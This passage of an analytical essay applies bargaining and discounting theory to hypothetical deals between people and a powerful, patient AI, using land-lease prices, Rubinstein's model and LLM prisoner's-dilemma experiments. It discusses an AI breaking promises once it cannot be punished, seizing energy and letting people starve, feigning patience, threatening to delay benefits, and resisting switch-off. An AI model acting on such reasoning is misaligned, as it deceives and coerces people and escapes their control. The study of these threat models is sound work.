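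The proposal also depends on people having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is more valuable elsewhere. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but if computing power is its scarcest resource, it does better to use that power to find primes and pay people to maintain the servers. The argument fails if energy is its scarcest resource, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take all the energy and let people starve.

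There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither finding involves a side that could soon do without the other.

### The argument that a superintelligence would break its promises

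Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, discuss that case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a significant part of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse, because the AI would have no reason to keep its promise once it was too powerful for them to punish.

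They don't expect a sense of honour to make an AI keep a deal at a loss. They think people sometimes do so because a general distaste for cheating was easier for evolution to produce than a precise calculation of when reputation matters, and they doubt that training an AI would happen to produce the same shortcut. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they expect this to fail as the system becomes much more capable, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four.

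Even if an AI could commit itself, people couldn't distinguish it from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should accept only if the chance that the car works is above 80%, and the seller's assurances don't help, because dishonest sellers give them too.

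Researchers have studied programs that can read each other's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and two FairBots cooperate even when they interact only once. Two superintelligences might reach agreements in a similar way. People can't reach such an agreement with an AI, because they would have to understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do after becoming far more intelligent.

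Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the usual argument that players have a reason to cooperate in a repeated game with an uncertain end. They say a party can sometimes tell that it has reached the last round, because it has become so strong that the other can no longer retaliate. Their example is the European powers that drove Native Americans off land that treaties had reserved for them.

Salib and Goldstein largely agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no incentive to cooperate if it could easily defeat people and had no use for their labour. The two pairs disagree about whether an AI that people can no longer punish would still gain more from dealing with them than from taking their resources, or, in Thompson's terms, whether T would stay above s. Salib and Goldstein think it could for a long time, because comparative advantage can survive even if AIs become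 better than people at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares think that keeping people healthy and free is almost surely not the best way for such an AI to get what it wants.

Comparative advantage shows that an AI could gain by trading with people who already have their own land and energy, but not that it would gain more than by taking the land and energy. If someone's work is worth 3 units a year to the AI, and the land and energy that support them would yield 5 if the AI used them itself, the AI gains more from seizure than from trade. Trade would be better only if the AI would lose more than the difference in the resulting conflict, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that would lose almost nothing. On that assumption their conclusion seems right, and a patient AI would have even more reason to seize the resources, since it would give more weight to what they would yield in later years.

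If an AI expects to outgrow people, its reasons to keep an agreement could weaken well before it does so. Suppose each year it has a probability q of becoming strong enough to take everything, and what it gets after that doesn't depend on how it behaved earlier. Then only the years before the change give it a reason for restraint, so q has the same effect in the calculation as a hazard. With Thompson's example numbers, a perfectly patient AI holds back only if q is below about 22% a year. An AI that expected to become that strong within three or four years would have no reason to wait if it could already seize the 100.

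### What language models do in repeated games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether language models respond to the chance that a game will continue. They entered models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above (5, 3, 1 and 0). The models played against each other and against simple programs such as *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Each prompt included the chance that the match would end after the current round and an instruction to maximise the model's total score.

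Points don't lose value with time, but the game may end after any round, so the effective discount factor is the chance of another round. When the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, the factor is 0.9 or 0.75, and cooperating with a grim-trigger player earns more points than defecting. When the chance is 75%, the factor is 0.25, and defecting earns more. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

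| Chance of ending after each round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's choices moved in the direction the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had least to gain from cooperating. After each phase of a tournament, extra copies of the more successful players were added. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

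Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and how often a model cooperates depends partly on its opponents, but this is unlikely to explain Gemini's 2% cooperation rate. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a player makes before seeing the opponent do anything.

Gemini was worse at judging how much the future was worth. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, it gave that chance as a reason to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term" and defected. Its opponent was a version of tit for tat that forgives a tenth of defections. Against this opponent, always cooperating earns 12 points on average and always defecting about 9. Gemini also did badly against grim trigger, the strategy that people follow in Thompson's exit game. With a 10% chance of ending, steady cooperation would bring about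 29 points per match. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22 over 20 matches because it kept trying defection against an opponent that responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match.

GPT-4o mini seems to cooperate more from habit than from calculation. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) likewise found that three older models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people usually do in this game. Such a habit could lead an AI to keep an agreement even when it would gain by breaking it, which would suit the town. But developers may not know in which situations the habit holds, and it can depend on how a prompt is worded. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that a prompt calling defection "a great strategy" would probably heavily bias the results.

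Varying the horizon without changing something else is also hard. That study compares matches of exactly 50 rounds with matches that have a 5% chance of ending after each turn. The second kind last only 20 rounds on average, so a difference in behaviour could come from their length or from their uncertain end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) instead pairs games that have a 0%, 50% or 75% chance of continuing after each round with games of exactly one, two or four rounds. The average lengths match, so any difference in behaviour should come from whether the model knows which round is the last.

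All these games keep the two players equally strong throughout, and none lets a player seize a lasting advantage. An experimenter could add a third move, a breach that loses the player 50 points but then brings one extra point in every later round. A model that plays for its long-run score should make this move only when the expected number of later rounds is more than 50. Longer games would then produce more breaches, which reverses the usual pattern. This would help to show whether a model cooperates in long games because that raises its score or because it tends to cooperate regardless.

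## What a long-term resource right is worth to each side

What the agent would lose by breaking an agreement depends partly on how much it values its part of the desert. If one side is more patient than the other, a division by date can give each side nearly everything it wants.

### Dividing the desert by date

Suppose the desert yields one unit of energy a year forever, starting now. A party values the whole stream at its effective horizon, 1/(1−δ). It values the stream from year T onwards at δ^T/(1−δ), because each benefit in it arrives T years later than the matching benefit in the whole stream. The share of a perpetual right's value that lies in year T and beyond is therefore

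δ^T.

The table applies this formula to a division after 99 years, a common length for leases.

| Discount rate | Value of the perpetual right, in units | Share in the first 99 years | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 101 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 9% | 91% |

If the town discounts at 5% a year and the agent at 0.1%, and the town takes the first 99 years and the agent everything afterwards, the town gets 99.2% of what the whole desert is worth to it and the agent gets 91%. Sharing each year's energy equally would give each side 50%. The 99.2% and 91% add up to more than 100% because they are fractions of different valuations. If both sides discounted at the same rate, their percentages would always add up to 100%, so no division by date could give both sides more than the equal split.

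English property law already values rights like the agent's. When a home is on a long lease, the landlord has the right to get it back when the lease ends. The Upper Tribunal (Lands Chamber) gives the example of a property worth £250,000 that won't be available for 50 years. According to Estates Gazette, the Lands Tribunal set the discount rate for flats at 5%. At that rate, the landlord's right has a present value of about £21,800. An agent that discounts at 0.1% would value the same right at about £237,800.

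If the agent can earn 5% elsewhere, it could invest the £21,800 instead and have £250,000 on the same date. Dividing the desert by date therefore produces a gain only if the agent wants the energy itself or has no equally good investment.

### Collapse, growth and depletion

The agent has to wait 99 years for its part, so it bears most of the risk that the agreement will fail. If the agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting until the handover. This reduces the agent's share from 91% to about 33%, even if its possession is safe from then on.

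If the 1% risk continues after the handover, the agent values a perpetual right at 91 units instead of 1,001. The first 99 years account for 60.5 of those 91 units, and all later years account for 30.5. The agent would then do better with half of each year's energy, worth 45.5 units, than with the right to the later years. This holds for any continuing risk above about 0.6% a year, so a division by date would appeal to even a very patient agent only if the agreement were very secure.

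The formula also assumes a constant benefit. If the benefit grows at a rate g, the share from year T onwards becomes ((1+g)/(1+r))^T. At 2% growth, a town that discounts at 5% gives up 5.7% of the desert's value instead of 0.8%, and at 4% growth it gives up 39%. A town that expects energy to become much more valuable should therefore be more reluctant to give up the later years. A yield that shrinks by 1% a year lowers the agent's valuation as much as a 1% risk of collapse each year.

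Unlike sunlight, an ore deposit can be used up, so a town with the only right to mine it for 99 years would have a strong incentive to empty it. The parties would therefore have to divide the ore by quantity. The agent could still let the town mine first, since a 99-year delay would reduce the value of the agent's half by only 9%.

Land can deteriorate too, because a holder whose right is about to end gains little from looking after it. *The time value of housing* (Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt, 2018), a study of London leases, adjusts for each property's condition partly for this reason.

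An irreversible change can matter even to an impatient town, because a large enough loss still counts after discounting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that in year 99 the desert becomes worth 1,000 times as much to people as it is now, perhaps because it is one of the last places where they can live. Discounted at 5% a year, that possibility is worth about 17 units today, nearly as much as the 21 units the whole desert is worth in the ordinary case. If the agent has covered the land with machinery by then, or won't sell it back, the town can't correct its mistake.

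### What leasehold prices reveal about people

The town's 5% is an assumption, but we can check it against property prices. In England and Singapore, people can buy a home as a *freehold*, which lasts forever, or as a *leasehold*, which typically lasts between 99 and 999 years. Buyers pay for most of a long lease upfront. If a freehold and a leasehold home are otherwise identical, the difference in price is the present value of living there, or collecting rent, after the lease ends in year T. Dividing this difference by the freehold price gives the share of the home's value that comes from year T onwards.

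Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, used the price difference between leaseholds and freeholds to estimate how people value benefits a century or more away. In almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales, leases with 80 to 99 years left sold for about 16% less than freeholds. The gap was 10% for leases with 100 to 124 years left and 3% for those with 150 to 300 years. In Singapore, it was about 12% for leases with 96 to 100 years left.

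These gaps are much larger than a conventional calculation predicts. Returns on housing are at least 6.5% a year and rents grow by about 0.7%, so buyers who discounted at a constant 6.5% would pay only 0.3% less for a 100-year lease than for a freehold. Giglio and colleagues need a discount rate of about 2.6% to match the observed gap, or 1.9% after subtracting rent growth. They infer that people discount distant benefits at lower rates than near ones.

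Differences between the homes don't seem to explain the gap. Giglio and colleagues found that London flats with short and long leases rented for similar amounts, which suggests they were equally good to live in. They also found no price gap between freeholds and leases with over 700 years left, which suggests buyers don't pay extra just to own a freehold.

Later evidence gives reason to doubt that last point. In *How Do Households Discount over Centuries*, Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo find that new Singapore apartments with 825 to 986 years left sell for 4–6% less than freeholds. A constant discount rate would have to be about 0.3% a year to produce that gap. Buyers may have very low discount rates for the distant future, or they may like owning something forever. If they like owning something forever, that preference may also explain part of the price gap between 99-year leases and freeholds.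 In *Declining discount rates in Singapore's market for privately developed apartments* (2022), the same researchers estimate that discount rates fall to between 0.5% and 1.5% a year by year 400.

English leaseholders have had a broad legal right to extend their leases since 1993, which also complicates the estimates. Bracke and colleagues avoid this problem by studying central London sales from 1987 to 1992. They also find that discount rates decline over longer horizons, but they estimate a rate of about 3% at 100 years, after subtracting rent growth. They estimate 2% for 2004 to 2013, so long-term discount rates in the same market can change considerably over time.

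The most serious challenge comes from *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2025), which compares the price of the same flat before and after its owner extends the lease, then subtracts the price growth of similar flats nearby whose owners didn't extend. Comparing each flat with itself removes any lasting difference between flats with long and short leases, which studies of different flats can only try to adjust for. The paper estimates an average rate of 3.5% and finds no sign that it declines at long horizons. The rate fell from around 5.2% in the early 2000s to 2.7% by 2024.

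The next table shows what the estimates imply for the desert, treating each as a constant rate. All are net of rent growth.

| Estimate | Net rate | Share of value after 99 years |
|---|---|---|
| Giglio and colleagues, 100-year leases | 1.9% | 15% |
| Bracke and colleagues, 1987–92 | 3% | 5% |
| Bracke and colleagues, 2004–13 | 2% | 14% |
| Bäcker-Peral and colleagues, average | 3.5% | 3% |
| Bäcker-Peral and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7% | 7% |

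A town that valued the desert as these buyers value homes would give up between 3% and 15% of the desert's value, several times the 0.8% in the original example. It would still keep at least 85%, so the division by date would look good to both sides. The comparison of the same flat over time is probably the better guide, and it supports the lower part of the range.

But these prices don't show how much people care about whoever is alive in a century. Someone who buys a 99-year lease planning to sell in ten years cares about the resale price, which depends on the next buyer, who may also plan to sell. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues find that owners extend almost every lease before it expires, so buyers also rarely expect anyone to lose the home. The desert's residents in year 99, however, might not have the option to extend.

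### The people alive in year 99

At a 5% discount rate, the people who sign the agreement value all the energy they give up after the first 99 years at 0.17 units, or about two months of the desert's output. If the residents of year 99 also discount at 5%, they will value the same energy at 21 units, or 125 times as much, because for them the loss starts at once.

If the town could really earn a 5% return, the signatories could compensate later residents by investing 0.17 units, which would grow to 21 units by year 99. But if the 5% reflects impatience and savings earn only 1%, the same fund would grow to only 0.45 units. In either case, every council in between would have to leave the money alone. So a discount rate based on investment returns is a better defence of the agreement than one based on impatience, but only if someone actually makes the investment.

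Beard and Kaczmarek offer a reason for people to favour their own generation. They imagine two collapsed mineshafts joined by a one-way tunnel from the first to the second. Only miners in the first shaft can rescue others there, but miners from either shaft can rescue those in the second. They conclude that miners in the first shaft should give priority to their own colleagues. Similarly, only people alive now can help the present generation, while later generations can be helped both by people alive now and by their own members. But this argument assumes that later people will have the means to help themselves, and giving away the desert removes some of those means.

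No generation consents to the borders, debts and laws it inherits, so lack of consent alone can't rule out a long agreement. The residents of year 99 might endorse this one if the alternative had been a war that the town would have lost. The agreement is unusual because they may be unable to undo it. A later council can repeal a law or renegotiate a debt, but it may have no way to recover land from a much stronger agent. In Singapore, where the government is by far the largest freeholder, privately leased land returns to public ownership when the lease ends, whereas the desert agreement would take land away from the public.

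### Why the most patient owner may end up with the capital

A patient agent might also acquire the desert without an agreement to divide it, by saving and buying it piece by piece. Frank Ramsey foresaw this pattern among people at the end of his 1928 paper on saving. In Beard and Kaczmarek's description, people who discount more than society as a whole would spend and borrow until they had only enough to subsist on, while more patient people built up savings. In 1980, Robert Becker proved a related result for households that earn wages and can't borrow against their future wages. In his model's long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

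This happens because saving drives down the return on capital. In the earlier example of two investors, the return stayed at 5%, so a town that discounted at 5% kept its wealth constant while the patient agent's wealth grew. But as the agent builds more solar farms, each additional one is likely to earn less. If the town has the same preferences as before and earns no wages, its wealth changes each year by a factor of (1 + return)/1.05. At a return of 3% it loses about 85% of its wealth in a century, and at 1% about 98%. The agent keeps adding capital until the return falls to its discount rate of 0.1%. The town loses its wealth without any theft or broken promise, through sales that it prefers to keeping what it sells.

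The result needs strong assumptions. Each household must keep its discount rate forever, or leave everything to heirs with the same rate. Property must be secure, and no government may tax the rich owner to support the others. An agent that cares only about what it collects itself must also face little risk of being replaced.

How much the agent and people save depends on how they value extra wealth as well as how patient they are. An agent that values every unit of energy equally would save everything as long as the return exceeded its discount rate. People usually want to spend more as they get richer, so the agent could overtake them in wealth even if it were slightly less patient.

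Becker's households can also live on their wages. More capital usually makes workers more productive, so the impatient households could earn more than before despite owning nothing. If AI systems could do most jobs more cheaply than people, wages might fall too low to live on, and losing capital would be much more serious.

Companies now own AI systems and collect what the systems earn, so only the patience of those companies and their shareholders matters. That would change if AIs could hold property, as Salib and Goldstein propose. Their proposal might prevent a violent conflict and still leave AIs owning almost everything.

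A public fund that reinvested as much as the most patient AI could preserve a human share of capital, even if everyone else spent freely. If several owners share the lowest discount rate, they can all keep capital in the long run, in proportions that depend partly on what they started with. But the fund would have to last for centuries, despite politicians who wanted to spend it.

### Rights that people cannot sell

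Another way to protect later generations is to make some of their rights *inalienable*, meaning that the holders can't sell them. Suppose the agreement permanently reserves a tenth of the desert for people and gives the agent the other nine tenths from year 99. The agent's share falls from 91% to 82%, a loss of about 91 units. The residents of year 99, who would otherwise have had nothing, keep land worth 2.1 units to them.

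This protection prevents the signatories from selling their rights to the later years of that tenth. They value those years at less than 0.02 units and the agent values them at 91, so both sides would prefer a sale at almost any price in between. A poor town might have used the money for a hospital. It also can't offer the reserved land as security for a loan. The more land the town reserves, the less the agent has to gain from keeping the agreement.

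A ban on sales would also have to cover long rentals. At a 5% discount rate, a 30-year rental transfers 77% of the land's value, so one generation could rent out the reserved tenth, collect most of its value, and leave the next generation waiting for the land. A shorter limit on rentals would protect later generations better but leave current residents with less to trade.

A right to renew would let each generation decide for itself whether to continue the agreement. Renewal terms vary widely between countries. Giglio and colleagues report that Singapore decides case by case and approved about 60% of applications between 2007 and 2010. In England, flat owners have a legal right to extend their leases by 90 years, but they must pay the full market value of the extension, as Bäcker-Peral and colleagues explain.

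The English rule wouldn't help the town if "full value" meant what the desert was worth to the agent. In year 99, the agent would want at least 94 units in return for another 99 years. Residents who discounted at 5% would value those years at only about 21 units, so they would let the right lapse even though they wanted the land.

The parties could instead fix a low renewal price in advance, such as 10 units. If every generation renewed, people would keep the whole desert, and the agent would receive 10 units every 99 years. It would value those payments at about 96 units today, compared with 907 for the land it would otherwise receive. The permanent reserve protects only a tenth of the desert, but it gives the agent about eight times as much to lose by breaking the agreement.

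## How unequal patience affects the terms of a bargain

The town and the agent value the desert so differently that both would prefer many divisions to no agreement. Patience also affects which one they settle on, because delay during the talks hurts the less patient side more. In the standard model of bargaining, the more patient side gets almost everything, but the model's assumptions don't fit a long-term agreement about land very well.

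### The alternating-offers game

Two players have to divide a prize, and neither gets anything until they agree. One player proposes a division. The other either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes a counter-proposal one period later. They can keep alternating proposals forever, but each period of delay multiplies the value of the prize to each player by that player's discount factor. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) works out how rational players would divide the prize if neither believes threats that the other wouldn't want to carry out.

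Let x be the share that player 1 asks for when proposing, and y the share that player 2 asks for when proposing. Player 2 can reject player 1's offer and get y one period later, so player 1 has to offer at least δ₂y and has no reason to offer more. The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes. This gives two equations:

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Substituting the second into the first gives player 1's share when proposing first:

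x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

When player 2 proposes first, player 1 gets δ₁x. Osborne (2018) derives the same shares in the lecture slides *ECO2030* and points out that the players agree on the first offer. Neither player waits, but what each would lose by waiting determines the terms.

Suppose a human has a discount factor of 0.90 per period and an AI has one of 0.99. If the human proposes first, the human gets (1 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.90 × 0.99), or 9.2%. The AI accepts the other 90.8% because that is what the 91.7% it could get by proposing next period is worth to it now (0.99 × 91.7%). If the AI proposes first, the human gets 8.3%.

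| Human's δ | AI's δ | Human's share when proposing first | Human's share when responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 16.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Making the first offer helps a little, but relative patience matters far more. A human with a discount factor of 0.90 gets about half the surplus when bargaining with an equally impatient AI, and less than a tenth with a much more patient one.

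### Why intelligence doesn't appear in the formula

Making offers more quickly doesn't help the impatient side. If the time between offers is a small fraction Δ of a year, each side loses about rΔ of the prize's value by waiting for the next offer, where r is its yearly discount rate. Then 1 − δ₂ is about r₂Δ and 1 − δ₁δ₂ is about (r₁ + r₂)Δ. The Δ cancels, so player 1's share approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

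Each side's share is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The formula uses continuously compounded rates, which are almost the same as annual rates when the rates are low. A town that discounts at 5% a year would get about 2% of the prize when bargaining with an agent that discounts at 0.1%, even if they exchanged offers every second.

A player's discount rate is separate from its intelligence, and being cleverer wouldn't help the AI in this game because both players already reason perfectly. If the AI were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.90 against the human's 0.99, the human would get over 90% however clever the AI was. This could happen if a very fast AI discounted by its own thinking time. Intelligence could still help the AI in ways that the game leaves out, such as finding another partner or persuading the town that the AI is more patient than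 it really is.

Delay can also be costly for reasons other than discounting. Rubinstein considers players who each pay a fixed cost for every period of bargaining, such as their negotiators' wages. If player 1's cost is even slightly lower, player 1 gets the whole prize. Over a long enough negotiation, the small difference would add up to more than the prize, so the player with the higher cost can't credibly hold out for any of it. An AI that can negotiate at almost no cost might therefore have an advantage over a town that pays lawyers, even if they are equally patient.

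### Bargaining over a date

The 2% result assumes a fixed prize that both sides value in the same way. This would be roughly right if they were dividing a single payment or a percentage of each year's energy. But the town cares mostly about the desert's early years, while the agent gives almost equal weight to the later ones, so they can do better by negotiating when the town hands over the desert.

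Suppose nobody uses the desert until they agree, and they take turns to make one offer a year. The agent would accept one more year of use by the town to avoid a one-year delay in the talks, since it gets the desert on the same date either way. This is true whatever its discount rate, so greater patience gives it no advantage. If the agent proposes a handover after T years, the town could reject this and get T + 1 years starting next year. The agent therefore has to choose T so that the town is indifferent:

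1 − δ^T = δ(1 − δ^(T+1)), which gives δ^T = 1/(1 + δ).

Here δ is the town's discount factor. If the town discounts at 5% a year, T is about 14 years, and the town gets about 49% of what the whole desert is worth to it. The agent gets all the energy after that, which at its discount rate of 0.1% is worth about 98.6% of the whole. Both sides do better than if the town got 2% of each year's energy and the agent got 98%.

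The town still does much worse than under the 99-year division, which gave it over 99% of the desert's value. But it gets about half, as it would from an equally patient partner, so the agent's patience doesn't put it at a disadvantage here. The town should therefore be wary of an agent that wants to negotiate only over percentages.

The game also assumes that neither side gets anything during the talks. If the town already lives on the desert and uses its energy, it can afford to wait, and the agent can gain only by offering something better than what the town already has. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' income during the talks depend on how both behave. Patient players can then settle on many different divisions, sometimes after a delay, so patience alone no longer determines the outcome.

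A prize that grows during the talks is another exception. If the desert's output rose by 2% a year, an agent that discounts at 0.1% a year would gain by delaying an agreement to split the output by percentage.

### Shared risks and deadlines

A risk that the talks will collapse makes the two sides' shares more equal. Osborne shows that this risk can replace impatience entirely as a reason to agree, using a version of the game in which both discount factors are 1. If both impatience and risk are present, the two sides' effective discount factors determine their shares. Suppose the two sides make frequent offers to divide a fixed prize, and both get nothing if the talks collapse. A 2% yearly risk of collapse raises the town's share from 2% to about 24%, and a 10% risk raises it to about 41%.

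These figures would be lower if the agent could keep something after a collapse. Suppose both sides are perfectly patient and the risk per period is small. If a collapse would leave the agent with 40% of the prize and the town with nothing, the agent would get about 70% in the bargain, which is its 40% plus half of the remaining 60%. An agent that could seize part of the desert if the talks failed would therefore get better terms without making a threat.

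A known deadline gives an advantage to whoever makes the last offer. In Osborne's two-round version, the player who makes the final offer can take the whole prize, because the other player must accept or get nothing. In round one, that player will therefore reject any offer worth less to them than taking the whole prize a round later. With discount factors of 0.90 for the human and 0.99 for the AI, the human gets 1% if the AI makes the last offer and 90% if the human does. This advantage shrinks slowly as the number of rounds grows. A human who proposes first still gets 60% in an eleven-round game, which ends with a human offer, but only 4% in a ten-round game, which ends with an AI offer.

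Such a deadline works only if the parties can't extend it. If round eleven passed without a deal, both sides would prefer a twelfth round to getting nothing, so an outside authority would have to enforce the deadline.

The AI may also be under time pressure because it could be replaced. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being replaced each period, cares only about what it collects itself, and would have an identical successor. Its effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.891. A human with a factor of 0.90 then gets 55% when proposing first and 50% when responding. The risk of replacement therefore makes the AI less likely to keep an agreement but willing to offer better terms. If it cares equally about what its successors collect, replacement has neither effect.

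A fixed retirement date can help people even more. If the AI will be switched off in three periods and the human will then get the whole prize, waiting is worth 0.90³, or 73%, of the prize to the human today, so they shouldn't accept less. This works only if the AI believes that its developer will switch it off and that it can't prevent this.

### Offers from a rival

An *outside option* is what a player can get by leaving the talks. Suppose a rival AI would give the human 30% of an equally valuable prize. The first AI then has to offer 30% instead of 8.3%, or the human will leave. A human who proposes first gets about 31%, because the AI would rather accept the rest than wait a period and offer 30% itself.

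An option worth 5% to the human would change nothing, because the human wouldn't leave 8.3% to get it. By contrast, even a small payment that the human would receive if the talks collapsed would improve the human's terms, because a collapse can happen when neither player wants it. *Bargaining theory with applications* (Muthoo, 1999) analyses both effects, along with discount rates and income during the talks, as separate sources of bargaining power. The AI's own options work the same way. An AI that could get 80% elsewhere gains nothing from that option while it expects about 91% here, but the option would keep its share from falling below 80% if the human's position improved.

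The rival wouldn't help the town if it colluded with the first AI or had no comparable land to offer. If the rival also has to approve the agreement, the model no longer predicts a particular division. Osborne notes that when more than two players must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium.

### Hidden patience

The formula assumes that each side knows the other's discount factor. *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (Rubinstein, 1985) drops this assumption. An AI could probably estimate people's patience fairly well, since governments publish their discount rates and housing markets provide more evidence. People would find it much harder to estimate the AI's, because they can't tell from its choices whether it is impatient or expects to be replaced.

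An impatient AI would gain by pretending to be patient. If its discount factor is 0.90 and the human knows this, it gets 47.4% when the human proposes first. If the human believes the factor is 0.99, it gets 90.8%. Since any AI could claim to be patient, the human has no reason to believe the claim unless something backs it up.

An AI can prove that it is patient by waiting. Suppose the human will offer it 90.8% only after it has held out for a certain number of periods. To an impatient AI, 90.8% after six periods is worth 48.3% now, slightly more than the 47.4% it can have at once, so it would wait. After seven periods, 90.8% is worth only 43.4% now, so it would take the earlier offer. A wait of seven periods is therefore enough to identify a patient AI. That wait reduces the value of the patient AI's share by about 7% and the human's by more than half, since 9.2% after seven periods is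 worth only 4.4% now to the human. So when the human doesn't know how patient the AI is, the two sides can end up with a delay that perfectly informed players would avoid, and the impatient side loses more from it.

Outside options can also work differently when the parties hide information. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer with a low valuation can show this by responding slowly, but may be unable to do so if the seller could lose patience and sell to someone else. Buyers with high valuations then can't always accept at once, and having the option leaves the seller worse off.

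The town can pretend to be patient too, by appointing a negotiator who is more patient than its residents or by instructing an AI system to act as if delay mattered little. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this with language models that negotiated a supply contract. The discount factor in a model's instructions could differ from the true factor, which reflected what the firm it represented actually lost from delay. When a selling firm's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models got the firm its best average result when their instructions set the factor at 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine sellers did best with instructions that gave the true factor.

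The pattern was less clear for buyers. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better when their instructions gave a lower factor, although theory suggests that a lower factor should weaken a buyer's position. Liang and Xu told each model the other's supposed discount factor, so the experiment didn't test whether a claimed factor would be believed. A town that announced a discount rate of 0.1% would face a more sceptical partner, particularly if its own budget used 5%.

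### Threatening to delay what people want

An AI might have bargaining power over people even if it cares about their welfare. In a 2010 debate on an online forum, one participant argued that an AI should discount human welfare at the same rate as people do. If it discounted more slowly, it could threaten to delay things people want. If it discounted faster, it could threaten them with a terrible future that would matter little to the AI.

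For example, suppose an AI can provide people with 100 units of benefit now or in twenty years. People who discount at 5% a year value the later benefit at 38 units, so they lose 62 if the AI waits. An AI that cares about the same benefit but discounts at 0.1% a year values it at 98, so it loses only 2. The AI could demand up to 62 units for acting now, and it would need only a small reason to carry out a threat to wait, such as wanting to be believed next time.

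This threat requires an AI that wants something besides human welfare, because otherwise it would have nothing to demand in return. An AI that cared only about human welfare might still impose the same delay without any threat, because it thought people would be better off investing for longer.

Another participant replied that an AI could want for people what they want for themselves. It would then give their welfare the same weight at each date as they do, without a discount rate of its own. This would remove the difference in discounting that the threat relies on, but the AI would also copy people's impatience, including any they would give up on reflection. The participant also thought that power mattered more than discount rates, since a machine much more powerful than people would probably get its way however it discounted. This objection applies to the whole alternating-offers game,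 which assumes that neither side can take the prize by force.

### Holding out for better terms

Patience can also make an agreement harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon made this point about treaties in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States first have to agree on terms and then keep to them. A longer shared future makes the terms easier to enforce, because each side has more to lose by cheating. But it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because the side that gets them will benefit for longer.

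Fearon models the talks as a *war of attrition*, in which each side insists on its preferred deal until one gives in. Suppose each side would get 60 units a year forever under its preferred deal and 40 under the other, but neither gets anything until one concedes. A side that holds out for a year gives up 40 units for a chance at an extra 20 every year. If it discounts at 5% a year, the extra income is worth about 400 units, ten times what it gives up. At 0.1%, the extra income is worth about 20,000 units, 500 times what it gives up.

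If both sides are equally patient, there is an equilibrium in which each has a constant chance of conceding at any moment. For neither side to prefer conceding at once, that chance has to be 2r a year, where r is their discount rate. The average wait is then 1/(4r), which is 5 years at a rate of 5% and 250 years at 0.1%. The longer wait is no worse for the patient parties than the shorter one is for the impatient parties, since in both cases each side expects the same value as it would get from conceding immediately. But the longer wait would be much worse for anyone who needs the energy in the meantime.

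In the alternating-offers game, the sides avoid this wait because they know each other's patience and can adjust an offer until it is just acceptable. The war of attrition is the better model when the prize is hard to divide or each side has publicly committed itself to a demand. Shorter agreements would reduce the incentive to hold out. If the terms applied for only ten years, the extra 20 units a year would be worth about 200 to even a very patient side. However, the parties would have to renegotiate every ten years, and the agent would have less to lose by breaking each agreement.

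### How people bargain

People don't follow the alternating-offers formula closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the result. The paper compared each opening proposal with the previous period's final agreement, before discounting. A model in which players tend to refuse unfair offers can explain the size of the differences.

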